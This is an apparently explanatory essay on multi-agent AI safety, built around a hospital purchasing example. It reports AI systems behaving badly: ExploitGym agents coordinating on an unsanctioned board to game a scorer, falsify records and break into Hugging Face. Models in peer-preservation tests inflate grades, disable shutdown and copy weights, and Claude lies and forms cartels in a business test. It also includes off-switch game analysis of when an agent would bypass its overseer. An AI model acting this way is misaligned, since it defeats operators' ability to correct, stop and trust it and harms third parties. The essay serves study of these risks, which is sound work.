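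Training agents to resist people who should not control them may also make them harder for their legitimate operators to correct. Anderson expects that pressure to withstand exploitation by other agents could make agents hold more firmly to their current goals. He cites Vending Bench Arena, a test in which agents compete in business. Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds in this test after Anthropic had trained it for business tasks and for resistance to adversarial agents. Anthropic removed both kinds of training for Opus 4.8, and the behaviour disappeared. The test supports Anderson's worry only indirectly, because it did not measure whether Claude accepted correction and does not show which kind of training caused the behaviour.

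A middle course is to fix a few prohibitions and let operators change everything else. Root rules that mostly forbid things follow this pattern. A mistaken prohibition usually does less damage than a mistaken objective, because it only blocks some useful actions, while agents keep pursuing a mistaken objective. The contractor loses very little if the firm permanently forbids orders from suppliers with forged safety certificates, but a permanent objective of low prices makes every later order worse. Prohibitions can still do serious harm. For example, a permanent ban on new suppliers could prevent the agents from buying enough infusion bags during a shortage.

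The hospital group might also want to bind its own future operators. It can't do so securely within a single rank, because later instructions replace earlier ones. OpenAI's example is a user who asks the model not to let them order sweets on impulse. If the user later requests a lava cake, the model asks whether they want to make an exception, and orders it if they do. thezvi thinks people should be able to bind themselves more firmly. For the hospitals, requiring two organisations to lift a limit would slow down a thief with one password, but also a legitimate contractor in an emergency, so it makes most sense for limits that rarely need changing.

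Someone still has to write the permanent rules, which gives others a reason to seize that position. The February 2025 edition of the Model Spec called the highest rank the platform level, and thezvi pointed out in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* (2025) that whoever holds it can change the other rules. Someone who seized that level could redirect many customers' agents at once, including those of a contractor that verifies every caller. The hospital group has no say in who holds that level, so its best protection is to stay able to switch its purchasing to another company's model or order by telephone.

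## How the agents' own goal-directed behaviour comes to steer the system

Switching the purchasing to another company's model may change little if the new agents read the old agents' notes and continue their work. The system then follows a direction that came from the agents, even though nobody stole a password or gave a wrong instruction, and each step in that direction can look like competent work.

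### How a useful sub-goal takes over

Suppose the ordering agent has to buy catheters, and each supplier has a 60% chance of having them in stock. The agent succeeds 60% of the time with an account at one supplier and 94% of the time with accounts at three. The same calculation applies to gloves or anaesthetics, so more accounts are useful whatever the agent has to buy. Instrumental convergence rests on this kind of reasoning, which an agent can follow without wanting power.

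Each extra account usually adds less than the one before. A fourth raises the chance of success to 97% and a fifth to 99%, so an agent that also has to save time would soon stop. An agent looking for a catheter that nobody makes any more never succeeds, so one more account always seems worth trying and it has no such stopping point.

Sub-goals also pass from one agent to another. During a shortage, suppliers ration infusion bags in proportion to forecast demand, so the ordering agent asks the forecasting agent to add 20% to its figures. The wards need 10,000 bags, the agents order 12,000, and the forecasting agent records the practice in the shared notes. When the shortage ends, the contractor replaces the forecasting agent. Its successor reads the notes, mistakes the last order for the real need and adds 20%, and the next successor does the same. Without anyone having decided to hoard, the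 agents now order 17,280 bags, 73% more than the wards need.

*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes goal drift as a temporary sub-goal coming to dominate the overall goal. In a group, this can happen when an agent puts its own role ahead of the joint task. The paper's example is an agent that checks answers and gives so much priority to accepting only those beyond doubt that it delays the work.

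The forecasting agents have no hidden goal. An agent that did, behaviour often called scheming, would pursue the goal in many different settings and conceal it from anyone who might correct it. The forecasting agents would readily explain the 20% if asked. A contractor could test whether the hoarding comes from the notes or the model by running the same model with empty notes. If the hoarding stops, it came from the notes. If the model also hoards in unrelated tasks, the model itself is suspect. However, a fresh agent that meets a new shortage may invent the same margin again, so clearing the notes does not guarantee a permanent fix.

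Anderson thinks developers underestimate "context-dependent" goals, which arise only in certain situations. Some safety arguments rely on evidence that current models don't pursue coherent goals across contexts. Even if that evidence is sound, copies of one model in the same situation are likely to go wrong together.

### Measuring goal drift

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether agents keep an assigned goal when their surroundings favour another. Each agent managed a fictional investment fund and had to pursue either high profits or low carbon emissions. No stock served both goals. The agent then received news articles and emails that favoured the other goal but contained no instruction to switch. The drift score measures how much this pressure reduces the share of money the agent puts into stocks that serve its assigned goal. If the share is 80% without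 pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2.

When the instructions only stated the goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 if the goal was profit and between 0.25 and 0.37 if it was low emissions. Drift fell significantly when the instructions called this the agent's "one and only goal". The most effective messages appealed to the agent's training to be helpful, for example by explaining what a pension fund would gain from a change of strategy.

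Another version of the experiment tested sub-goals by having the agent first make money, as a means of cutting emissions later, and then return to its main goal. In 240 runs, some with histories of more than 90,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after switching back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of pursuing the sub-goal. Agents generally drifted more by failing to sell old stocks than by buying wrong ones. Similarly, the ordering agent might place every new order correctly but leave last year's standing orders running.

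Most drift scores were much lower when Arike and colleagues replaced the sub-goal phase with meaningless filler of equal length, so the length of the history alone did not explain the drift. When they replaced only the agent's earlier responses with nonsense, drift rose with the number of such examples. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of behaviour in their history, but most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

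### Drift inherited from another agent

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading experiment with newer models in *Inherited Goal Drift*. These models hardly drifted over 30 rounds of pressure when they worked from their own histories. The researchers then had each model take over from GPT-4o mini after GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 rounds. Each new model received GPT-4o mini's history, along with instructions that still stated the profit goal.

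Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued and generally increased the drift. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually recognised the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini kept to it consistently. In a harder test, where the older model had spent 32 rounds on a sub-goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the main goal within ten rounds. Other models often invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks. Choi and colleagues found something similar when a large model inherited a small one's records and checked its work less often.

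Another test is more relevant to a change of operator. After a model had pursued profit for 15 rounds, the researchers rewrote its original instructions to make low emissions the goal. A contractor does much the same when it edits the agents' objective but leaves their records in place. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal, while the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately.

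How often a model followed the system's instructions over a user's conflicting message did not predict how well it resisted drift. Qwen3-235B did so more often than any other model except the two newer ones from OpenAI, yet it was among the models most likely to inherit drift. A contractor that has confirmed its agents rank instructions correctly still doesn't know whether they will follow a new objective after a year of working towards the old one.

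Inherited drift was much weaker in a second setting, where agents prioritised emergency department patients. Menon and colleagues suspect that the simpler task made it easier for agents to recover. The assigned goal was to put insured patients first, and the pressure was to put the sickest first, so most people would probably have preferred the agent that drifted. The researchers also warn that agents which hold firmly to a goal may be harder to correct. A low drift score is therefore desirable only if the goal is right and the operator can still change it.

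These experiments gave models from 2025 or earlier a choice between two clear goals. Evidence about agents deployed for long periods is weaker. *Agent Drift* (2026) projects a 42% fall in task success and a 3.2-fold rise in human interventions, but both figures come from a simulation.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face involved far more agents, and nobody had designed it as a test of drift. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed how it developed. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

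From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of security tests. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but some of those looking for ways to cheat noticed traces of other agents in an internal system they all used.

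On the evening of 8 July, one of these agents left a message there asking for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, nearly ten a minute. A person reading one every 30 seconds would need 73 eight-hour working days to read them all.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the required data for any of their tasks. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that an automatic scorer would examine the record of their work and reject data obtained in the wrong way. They therefore worked together for days to fool the scorer, and eventually carried out the attack for the same purpose. As far as the investigators could establish, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have passed by just submitting the data.

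About ten hours after the board began, an agent with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger remaining budget introduced itself. The founder sent this successor a file of its findings and unfinished projects. The successor then gave out hundreds of assignments, roughly 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Wijk and colleagues estimate that its share fell from about 20% on 9 July to 5% by 11 July, but call these estimates uncertain. Agents that received assignments often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents sampled at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to the successor. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 49%.

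On 10 July an agent found working credentials for Hugging Face, and the next day agents entered the company's internal systems. More than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board quickly joined in, and about 700 agents took part in total.

Around 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including the attack's main coordinators, and activity fell sharply. The investigators do not know why the runs ended, although they suspect that some outside process killed them. Many ordinary agents stopped too, and those still running had found nothing useful about the scorer, so the drop doesn't show whether the swarm depended on its coordinators or what would happen if an operator removed only them. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

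The board remained after its first users were gone. After 13 July, a later group of agents found it and adopted the first group's method of signing messages to prove who wrote them.

### How agents came to direct one another

Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify why 100 agents joined the attack in the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons. Information about the scorer or access to it was wanted by 97, while 89 wanted solutions or records of other agents' work, 25 had an assignment, and 21 wanted to help other agents. Most had no assignment and joined because they shared an objective and had read on the board that others were making progress. The successor did not lead the attack, and it lost interest when its own line of enquiry failed.

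The group could also get agents to act against their own interests. Running some experiments was likely to make an agent fail its task, so other agents looked for volunteers with little budget left. One volunteer reasoned that "We should obey collective" but later tried to postpone its experiment by two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise because the result would help hundreds of others, and the volunteer apparently went ahead.

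Agents also sometimes restrained one another. One agent was considering emailing a stranger to ask for access to some data, and asked the board for consent first. Another objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent dropped the idea. In another case, an agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a riskier plan, received none and proceeded. Both agents treated the board as entitled to give permission, although nobody at OpenAI had given it that authority.

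Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One declined to take part, and another kept using its access but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. In DeepMind's mathematics experiment, by contrast, the whistleblowers openly objected to the cheating.

Anderson offers a likely reason for this difference. An OpenAI agent was unlikely to discover the board unless it was already exploring ways to cheat, so its members were not representative of all the agents. DeepMind gave its board to every agent from the start. Some of OpenAI's agents also saw no way to reach a human and did not look for one.

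### How far the evidence can be trusted

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the dates and could remove non-public information from the published text. The investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say otherwise.

Their roughly 1,300 transcripts covered just over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board. No one could read that much in six days, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. It made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was analysing. The investigators warn that it may have overstated the quality of the agents' reasoning or coordination. They did not check the classification of the 100 agents in detail, so those counts are rough.

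The test conditions were also unusual. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent, and the investigators could not run that model themselves. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol with its safeguards against cyberattacks switched off. Because OpenAI had also disabled its monitoring, the incident cannot be used to estimate how often monitored agents would behave this way.

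Agents from another company have behaved similarly on a smaller scale. According to Anderson, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a real attack during a security test. It had pressured the maintainer of an open-source program to accept harmful code. Copies of the model also coordinated with agents from other test runs through public code repositories, and used accounts that other agents had created. Agents in one run thus used what agents in another had left behind, as they did on OpenAI's board.

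### Were the agents only pursuing their score?

*walter mitty effects in ai incident* describes two opposite readings of the Hugging Face attack. Some commentators see the beginnings of a machine civilisation, with institutions, self-sacrifice and a culture handed to successors. Sceptics see an ordinary security failure caused by poor isolation, exposed credentials, excessive privileges and an irresponsible test. The sceptics can explain how the agents got out, but not why hundreds of them used the opportunity, often after noting that the attack was outside their task.

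The agents' pursuit of a high score explains much of this. OpenAI had given them a test to pass, and almost all the agents that were classified wanted to know how the scorer worked. The score was a proxy for skill at security work, and when the agents could not raise it in the intended way, they looked for another. One agent had prepared a risky experiment that might have helped the whole board, but removed it because it judged that the danger to its own task outweighed the benefit.

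The agents that sacrificed their chances fit this explanation less well. Many of them believed that the scorer would reject them anyway, and one put the value of continuing its own task at "maybe already near zero". A score-seeker loses nothing by giving up a worthless chance, but it gains nothing either, so something else must have made these agents help. They may have helped because OpenAI trained agents to work under a coordinator. Another possibility, proposed in *When Models Identify as a Swarm*, is that agents which come to think of themselves as members of a swarm may accept tasks from others even when those tasks do not serve their own goal. Researchers could test this by giving agents the same requests with and without language about a swarm.

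The available evidence suggests that the agents first sought a pass, then became more willing to cooperate than that goal required. Neither behaviour requires a lasting hidden goal, which makes the incident more relevant to ordinary operators. A contractor that tells its agents to find a discontinued catheter, gives them shared notes and lets them run for days has created several of the same conditions without intending any harm.

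### Do swarms become more ambitious?

Anderson argues that swarms will tend to have more ambitious goals than the individual agents that form them. He bases this argument on formation, drift and selection, and says the Hugging Face incident gives it mixed support. He published it on the same day as the METR and Redwood investigation.

In the formation step, an agent with an ambitious goal needs more resources, so it is more likely to fail alone and to recruit others. The founder of the board did seek help after getting stuck, as the argument predicts, but it was stuck on a faulty test question and its goal was only to pass. Anderson expects that as models improve, the agents that get stuck most often will be those with the most ambitious goals. This would follow if difficulty were the only obstacle, but some modest tasks are impossible for any model, such as buying a catheter that nobody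 makes.

Anderson describes drift as a process inside a swarm. Agents occasionally acquire new goals, and those with ambitious goals have more reason to spread them, so the swarm's goals may become more ambitious. He calls this step more speculative and notes that OpenAI's swarm kept to the modest aim of getting the answers to its tests. The METR and Redwood investigators found that it mainly sought information about the scorer, but that aim is equally modest. The swarm's methods did escalate. In pursuit of a passing score, the agents went from asking for ideas to falsifying parts of their own records and then to attacking another company, Hugging Face. Their final goal had not changed, so an operator that watches only for new goals would miss this kind of escalation.

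In the selection step, someone removes swarms, and those that survive will tend to be the more persistent and covert ones. Anderson infers that they will also be more ambitious. Suppose there are 100 swarms, 10 of them persistent, and each clean-up removes 90% of the ordinary swarms but only 30% of the persistent ones. After two clean-ups, about one ordinary swarm and five persistent ones remain. The persistent share has risen from 10% to 84%, but the number of persistent swarms has halved. Clean-ups make matters worse only if the survivors then recruit others or pass on their habits.

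Anderson's evidence for selection is that OpenAI cleared an earlier message board without having detected it, and that agents later set one up again. Details from Wijk and colleagues weaken this example. OpenAI replaced the system on 6 July and says that this erased every message. The agents that built the new board two days later belonged to new runs, and the agent that founded it did not know that others had opened a smaller board five hours earlier. It seems more likely that similar agents in the same situation reinvented the board than that a persistent swarm survived.

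The models may still have learned to use unsanctioned message boards during training, where OpenAI has said agents used them from May onwards. Anderson also expects accounts of the incident to enter the data used to train future models. He does not expect a large effect from this one case, but thinks that repeated incidents could strengthen the tendency with each generation of models. If a new operator deleted all the old notes, a habit learned in training would remain.

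More ambitious swarms would also have to become better organised to achieve their goals. Anthropic describes true multi-agent systems as still at an early stage. In its experience, agents work well together when they can treat one another as tools with defined inputs and outputs, but struggle with long-lived peers and no clear hierarchy. The agents in OpenAI's swarm had such trouble too, as they impersonated one another by accident, raised false alarms and overwrote shared work. In the days the investigators studied, the swarm built tools and broke into another company, but it never found a general way to fool the scorer.

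## Stopping and correcting agents that depend on one another

An operator must be able to stop its agents if they hoard infusion bags or break into another company. The attempt can fail because the agents resist. Even if they obey, stopping them can do harm when other agents or people still rely on their work.

Research on corrigibility deals mainly with agents that resist correction. Nate Soares and colleagues, who set out the problem in 2015, wanted an agent that accepts correction, avoids deception and repairs broken safety measures. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) focuses on a narrower aim, an agent that shuts down on request and does not try to prevent the request. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) calls an agent "submissive" if it does this for anyone, not just its legitimate operator.

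### Why an agent might leave its off switch alone

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when an agent does better by letting a person switch it off. In their game, the agent moves first and can act without asking, propose the action and wait for the person's decision, or switch itself off. The agent aims to do whatever is best for the person but is unsure what that is.

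Suppose the ordering agent is considering a large purchase of infusion bags. It gives the purchase a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the hospitals and a 40% chance of being worth −10, because the bags might expire. Switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth, on average,

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.

If the agent waits, a person who always judges correctly will approve a good purchase and block a bad one. Waiting is then worth

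0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The agent gains 4 on average by waiting, because in 40% of cases the person prevents a loss of 10. The agent has this reason to wait if it doubts its own plan and trusts the person's judgement, even if it has no built-in tendency to obey. If it were certain the purchase was good, it would expect 10 whether or not it waited, so waiting would gain it nothing.

But people make mistakes. If the person wrongly blocks a good purchase, or wrongly approves a bad one, with probability e, waiting is worth

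0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.4 × (−10) × e = 6 − 10e.

This is more than 2 only if e is below 0.4, which is also the agent's own chance of being wrong if it acts. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the agent benefits from asking a person only if that person errs less often than it does. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not show the child a big red off switch.

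### When a less informed operator takes over

The same agent may therefore accept correction from one operator and bypass the next. Suppose the hospital group's purchasing department misjudged 10% of such purchases, and the contractor misjudges 30% with the firm's notes on which wards use which bags and 45% without them.

| Who decides | Error rate | Value of waiting | Agent's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
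| Purchasing department | 10% | 5 | Wait |
| Contractor with the notes | 30% | 3 | Wait |
| Contractor without the notes | 45% | 1.5 | Act at once |

Although nobody has changed the agent, it now has a reason to avoid oversight. Garber and colleagues found a related effect in a version of the game where the two sides have different information. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises their finding as showing that private information can lead even aligned agents to resist shutdown. The firm's notes therefore improve the contractor's decisions and give the agent a reason to wait for them.

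If the agent is right that a purchase has a 60% chance of being good, bypassing the uninformed contractor is better for the hospitals by 0.5 on average. But if the true chance is only 30%, acting loses 4 on average, while relying on the contractor's poor judgement loses only 1.5. If these are the only two possibilities, the hospitals do better with an agent that waits unless its estimate is right more than five times in six. A new operator will rarely have the records to show that the estimate is that reliable.

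The agent also has to estimate the contractor's error rate, and if it overestimates it, it will bypass a competent operator. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) includes the extreme case, in which an agent that expects the human to choose the worst option never has a reason to ask.

*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* criticises the original result for assuming a single round, a rational human and feedback that carries no penalty. In the purchasing example, waiting for the old department was worth 5, so acting becomes better if the delay reduces that value by more than 3. During a shortage, a review queue of 2 hours and 40 minutes could easily reduce it that much. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that the original result also requires the agent to have no other source for what the person knows. If the agent can learn the same thing from the wards' stock records,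 it may do better to disable the switch, read the records and decide for itself.

Some newer proposals don't rely on the agent's doubt. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* ranks an agent's objectives strictly, putting deference and keeping the switch usable above a limited reward for the task. *Corrigibility Transformation* describes a way to modify nearly any goal so that the agent accepts changes through designated channels. An agent built like this would wait even for the contractor that errs 45% of the time. These are mathematical results about agents with precisely specified goals. Developers train language models on text and tasks, and nothing guarantees that the resulting agents weigh decisions this way.

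### Learning without learning to avoid the switch

Interruptions may reduce the reward of an agent that learns from experience. MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) explains that the agent may then learn to avoid them, for example by disabling the stop button. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) looked for learning methods that keep an agent from learning to prevent or seek interruptions. The agent should end up behaving as well as if nobody had ever interrupted it.

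Whether an agent learns to avoid being stopped can depend on a small detail of its learning rule. Suppose an ordering agent can buy through a portal that staff watch, where a completed purchase earns 10, or through one that nobody watches, where it earns 7. Staff cancel half the purchases on the watched portal, and these earn nothing. The learning method Sarsa values each step by what the agent actually did next, including the cancellations, so it values the watched portal at only 5 and the agent learns to use the other one. Q-learning instead values each step by the best action available next, which is still a completed purchase. The watched portal therefore keeps its value of 10, and the agent still prefers it.

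Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible and that Sarsa needs only a small change, which is to learn from the action the agent would have taken without the interruption. Both results require the agent to keep trying all its options.

These guarantees can fail when several agents learn together. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Each earns reward for speed and loses some for driving too close to the car in front. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes over and brakes, but never when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Since braking slows both cars, Bob's car learns to accept the small penalty and follow too closely. Adam's brake still works, but he is afraid to use it when he wants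 to slow down for snow. This can happen even if each car uses a method that is safely interruptible on its own.

In a purchasing example, one agent buys gloves and another buys catheters. They save $10 per delivery if both use a new supplier, $6 if both use the old one, and nothing if they choose different suppliers. The glove agent always chooses the new supplier, but cautious staff switch it back to the old one four times out of five. The catheter agent sees only its own choices and savings. It saves an average of $2 with the new supplier and $4.80 with the old one, so it learns to avoid the better supplier even though staff never interrupted it.

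El Mhamdi and colleagues set two conditions for safe interruptibility in a group. The agents must keep trying every action in every situation despite interruptions, and what an agent learns from a given situation and set of actions must not depend on how often people interrupt. If every agent can see what the others did, a learning rule such as Q-learning can meet the second condition. The catheter agent would then record $10 for sharing the new supplier and nothing for a split, however often staff stepped in.

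Agents that see only their own actions can fail even in very simple games, because they learn the other agents' interrupted behaviour. Discarding the affected experience fixes this. If the catheter agent ignores every delivery for which staff overruled the glove agent, the remaining fifth of deliveries show the new supplier's true value of $10. This requires a reliable signal of each interruption. A contractor that trains new agents on the hospital group's old records cannot remove the distortion if those records don't mark which orders staff changed.

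The drawback of continuing to try everything is that agents keep making random choices. Under one schedule that El Mhamdi and colleagues prove sufficient, with its constant set to 1, agents still choose at random about 7% of the time after a million steps. They designed the schedule for the worst case, in which an operator tries to interrupt every agent at every step, and they expect faster schedules to work in practice. Even so, agents should do this learning in a simulator, not with real anaesthetics.

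Safe interruptibility also conflicts to some extent with the off-switch game. In the game, the agent values the switch because a person's decision to press it is evidence that the plan was bad. A safely interruptible agent doesn't learn this from being interrupted, so the operator has to correct its objective separately. Neither approach covers what an agent writes down. An agent whose training has ended can still record in the shared notes that staff suspend orders of more than 500 boxes, and its successor may use the note to keep its orders below that number.

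### Agents that would wait alone but not together

Agents can also undermine an off switch without learning anything, by anticipating one another. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) models several agents that choose at the same time whether to act, wait for a person or switch off. It calls an agent individually corrigible if, when all the other agents are off, waiting is at least as good for it as acting or switching off.

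They define a corrigible group using the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no agent could do better by changing only its own. A group is corrigible if everyone waiting is such an equilibrium and if, in every equilibrium, waiting is at least as good for each agent as its other options.

The simplest example, from an earlier version of the paper, involves two nations whose AI systems detect a threat to undersea cables. Each system can respond alone or wait for its government. In each cell, the first number is the value to system A and the second is the value to system B.

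| | B acts | B waits | B switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A acts | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| A waits | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| A switches off | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

Each agent is individually corrigible, because when the other is off it gets 5 by waiting and 4 by acting. If both are on and both wait, each gets 6 and neither has a reason to change. But if A expects B to act, it gets 3 by acting and 2 by waiting. Both acting is therefore also an equilibrium, which makes the group incorrigible by Agrawal and colleagues' definition. If A is sure that B will not switch off, it does better by acting once it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to act. A credible assurance that B will wait could restore the better outcome, in which both wait.

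Those two systems serve rival governments, but the problem also arises when agents serve the same person and share results. Agrawal and colleagues proved that individually corrigible agents form a corrigible group if the value of their joint action is the sum of the values of their individual actions. Otherwise, one agent's choice can change what another gains by waiting.

To show how, they use a person who makes more mistakes when little is at stake. If an agent's estimate of an action's value follows a normal distribution with average μ and standard deviation σ, the agent is willing to wait only if

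|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β),

where β measures how erratic the person's decisions are. With σ and β both equal to 1, the limit is 0.5. An ordering agent that expects 0.4 from its order would wait if it were alone. If a second agent has already ordered and a shared delivery adds 0.15, the first agent expects 0.55 and acts. A handover can have the same effect, because a contractor twice as erratic as its predecessor halves the limit to 0.25.

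In the paper's main example, two agents each control an advertising campaign under one manager. Running both campaigns splits the budget 40 to 60. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48. An agent acting alone would rather ask the manager before launching, since waiting is worth 0.49 and launching 0.48. When both agents are present, the only equilibrium is for both to launch without asking. If one agent waits, the manager can run only the other campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money. The agent can prevent this by launching its own campaign.

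The formula implies that the failure does not depend on the thin margin between 0.49 and 0.48. Launching both campaigns is an equilibrium whenever each agent expects more than 0.3 from its own campaign and an equal loss from the other's, and such agents would be individually corrigible up to 0.5. Agrawal and colleagues also say they found the failure with many other ways of combining values, but left the plots for a longer version of the paper.

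The model has only two agents, which cannot communicate, and "acting" includes overriding the manager's switch. An operator is better protected if the agents cannot override the switch, but they would still have a reason to finish before anyone presses it. For example, the purchasing agents could place their orders before the contractor's staff arrive.

### Do models protect one another from shutdown?

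These games derive behaviour from assumed goals. In 2026, computer scientists at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses tested what existing models do when carrying out a task faithfully would cause another model to be shut down. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, describes scenarios at a fictional company in which a model either graded another model's work or managed the files containing the other model's weights. The researchers never instructed the model to protect the other one.

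All seven models in the first report sometimes protected another model, a behaviour the researchers call peer preservation. They inflated its grades, disabled its shutdown mechanism or copied its weights elsewhere, and some behaved differently when they thought people were watching. The conference abstract, *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, reports the same result for all eight models it lists, including Claude Opus 4.5.

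The researchers varied the relationship between the models through records of earlier collaboration. These gave the other model trust scores of 9.5, 5.2 and 2.1 out of 10 in the good, neutral and bad conditions. Models protected trusted peers more, but they still protected bad ones. The highest rates come from particular models and conditions. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted peer in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97%. The presence of a peer also affected self-preservation. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31% of trials on average when a peer was present and in 1% when it was alone.

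Claude Haiku 4.5 usually objected openly, refusing tasks that would shut down a peer and arguing that the peer deserved an appeal. An operator can at least see a refusal and reassign the task, whereas an inflated grade looks like ordinary work.

An independent replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, tested five of the models and found effects in the same direction in most scenarios. Rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original rates, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team also got different results when it retested Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up, so the reported 99.7% rate may not describe the version now in use.

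The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low grade. Across four models, it found no significant difference between protection of people and protection of AI peers. This counts against the idea that the models feel solidarity with other AIs, and a general reluctance to harm a colleague would explain it better. The Berkeley team lists an overgeneralised idea of harm among the possible causes, along with role-play and imitation of training data. The result is a problem for an operator that needs honest grades, whatever the cause.

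The scenarios may not closely resemble real work. Google DeepMind found that earlier cases of models resisting their own shutdown came largely from prompts that stressed the goal's importance, and that the risk fell to almost nothing without such language. Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley research, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained none. But the scenarios did include a history of friendship or hostility, which has little bearing on a grading task, and a model may take it as a hint about how to behave. The team also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently copied weights in agent software that companies use, although the scenario was still invented. Another weakness is that a small language model scored some of the behaviours, and the replicators checked only 50 of its scores by hand.

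Agents don't always protect one another, as the lockouts in Anthropic's codebase experiment showed. Those agents were competing for a shared machine, while the Berkeley models were protecting colleagues. A contractor that asks one purchasing agent to decide whether another should stay in service should therefore expect their history to influence the decision, for or against the other agent. Anderson recommends that monitors always run on a different model from the agents they watch, ideally from a different family. That reduces the chance of shared faults, but it would not remove a bias that models also show towards people.

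### When every agent stops on request and the stop still does harm

Suppose three agents manage infusion bags at one hospital. A stock agent records every hour how many bags are on the shelves. An ordering agent reads the record and orders enough bags to bring the recorded stock up to 1,000, and a nearby depot delivers them within the hour. A transfer agent brings in 50 bags an hour from a neighbouring hospital while the record shows a shortage.

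At 9:00 the stock agent records 700 bags. At 9:05 the contractor stops it because it has been miscounting gloves. The agent obeys at once, but its last figure stays in the record. At 10:00 the ordering agent buys 300 bags and the transfer agent fetches 50. The record still shows 700 an hour later, so both repeat what they did. By 17:00 they have done this eight times. The wards have used 160 bags, and the hospital now holds

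700 + 8 × (300 + 50) − 160 = 3,340 bags.

That is 2,340 more than it wants, and the neighbouring hospital has lost 400. Training the agents to be more corrigible would not have helped, because none of them resisted and either of the other two would have stopped if asked.

The contractor could have avoided this by stopping the ordering and transfer agents first. The hospital would then have had 700 bags, enough for 35 hours at 20 an hour, and staff could have counted the shelves and ordered by telephone. With only six hours' supply of an anaesthetic, staff would have to start ordering almost immediately. Another safeguard is to make both agents ignore any figure more than two hours old. With that rule, they would have acted at 10:00 and 11:00 and then stopped, leaving 1,360 bags.

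Other dependencies can undo a stop. A program that restarts crashed agents may treat the stop as a crash and restart the stock agent. Another agent may also take over the work, as the successor on OpenAI's message board did after receiving the founder's file. The contractor needs to know about these dependencies before it stops anything, and a stop drill could reveal some of them.

When a stop causes harm, the logs can help show why. If the agent kept working or interfered with the switch after the request, it was unwilling to stop. If it stopped and others that relied on it caused the damage, the contractor has to stop the agents in a different order or provide a substitute for the missing work.

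Dependence can also make an agent less willing to stop. The off-switch game gave a stopped agent a value of 0, but suppose that blocking the purchase leaves the wards short and has a value of −4. Waiting for a perfect judge is then worth 4.4 instead of 6. If the person errs at rate e, waiting is worth 4.4 − 10.8e, which beats acting only if e is below about 22%, compared with 40% before. The contractor with the firm's notes gets 30% of decisions wrong, so the agent no longer has a reason to wait for its decision. If the contractor's staff can quickly order the bags by telephone, a stop does the wards little harm, and the agent again has a reason to wait.

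## How competition keeps a system running whoever operates it

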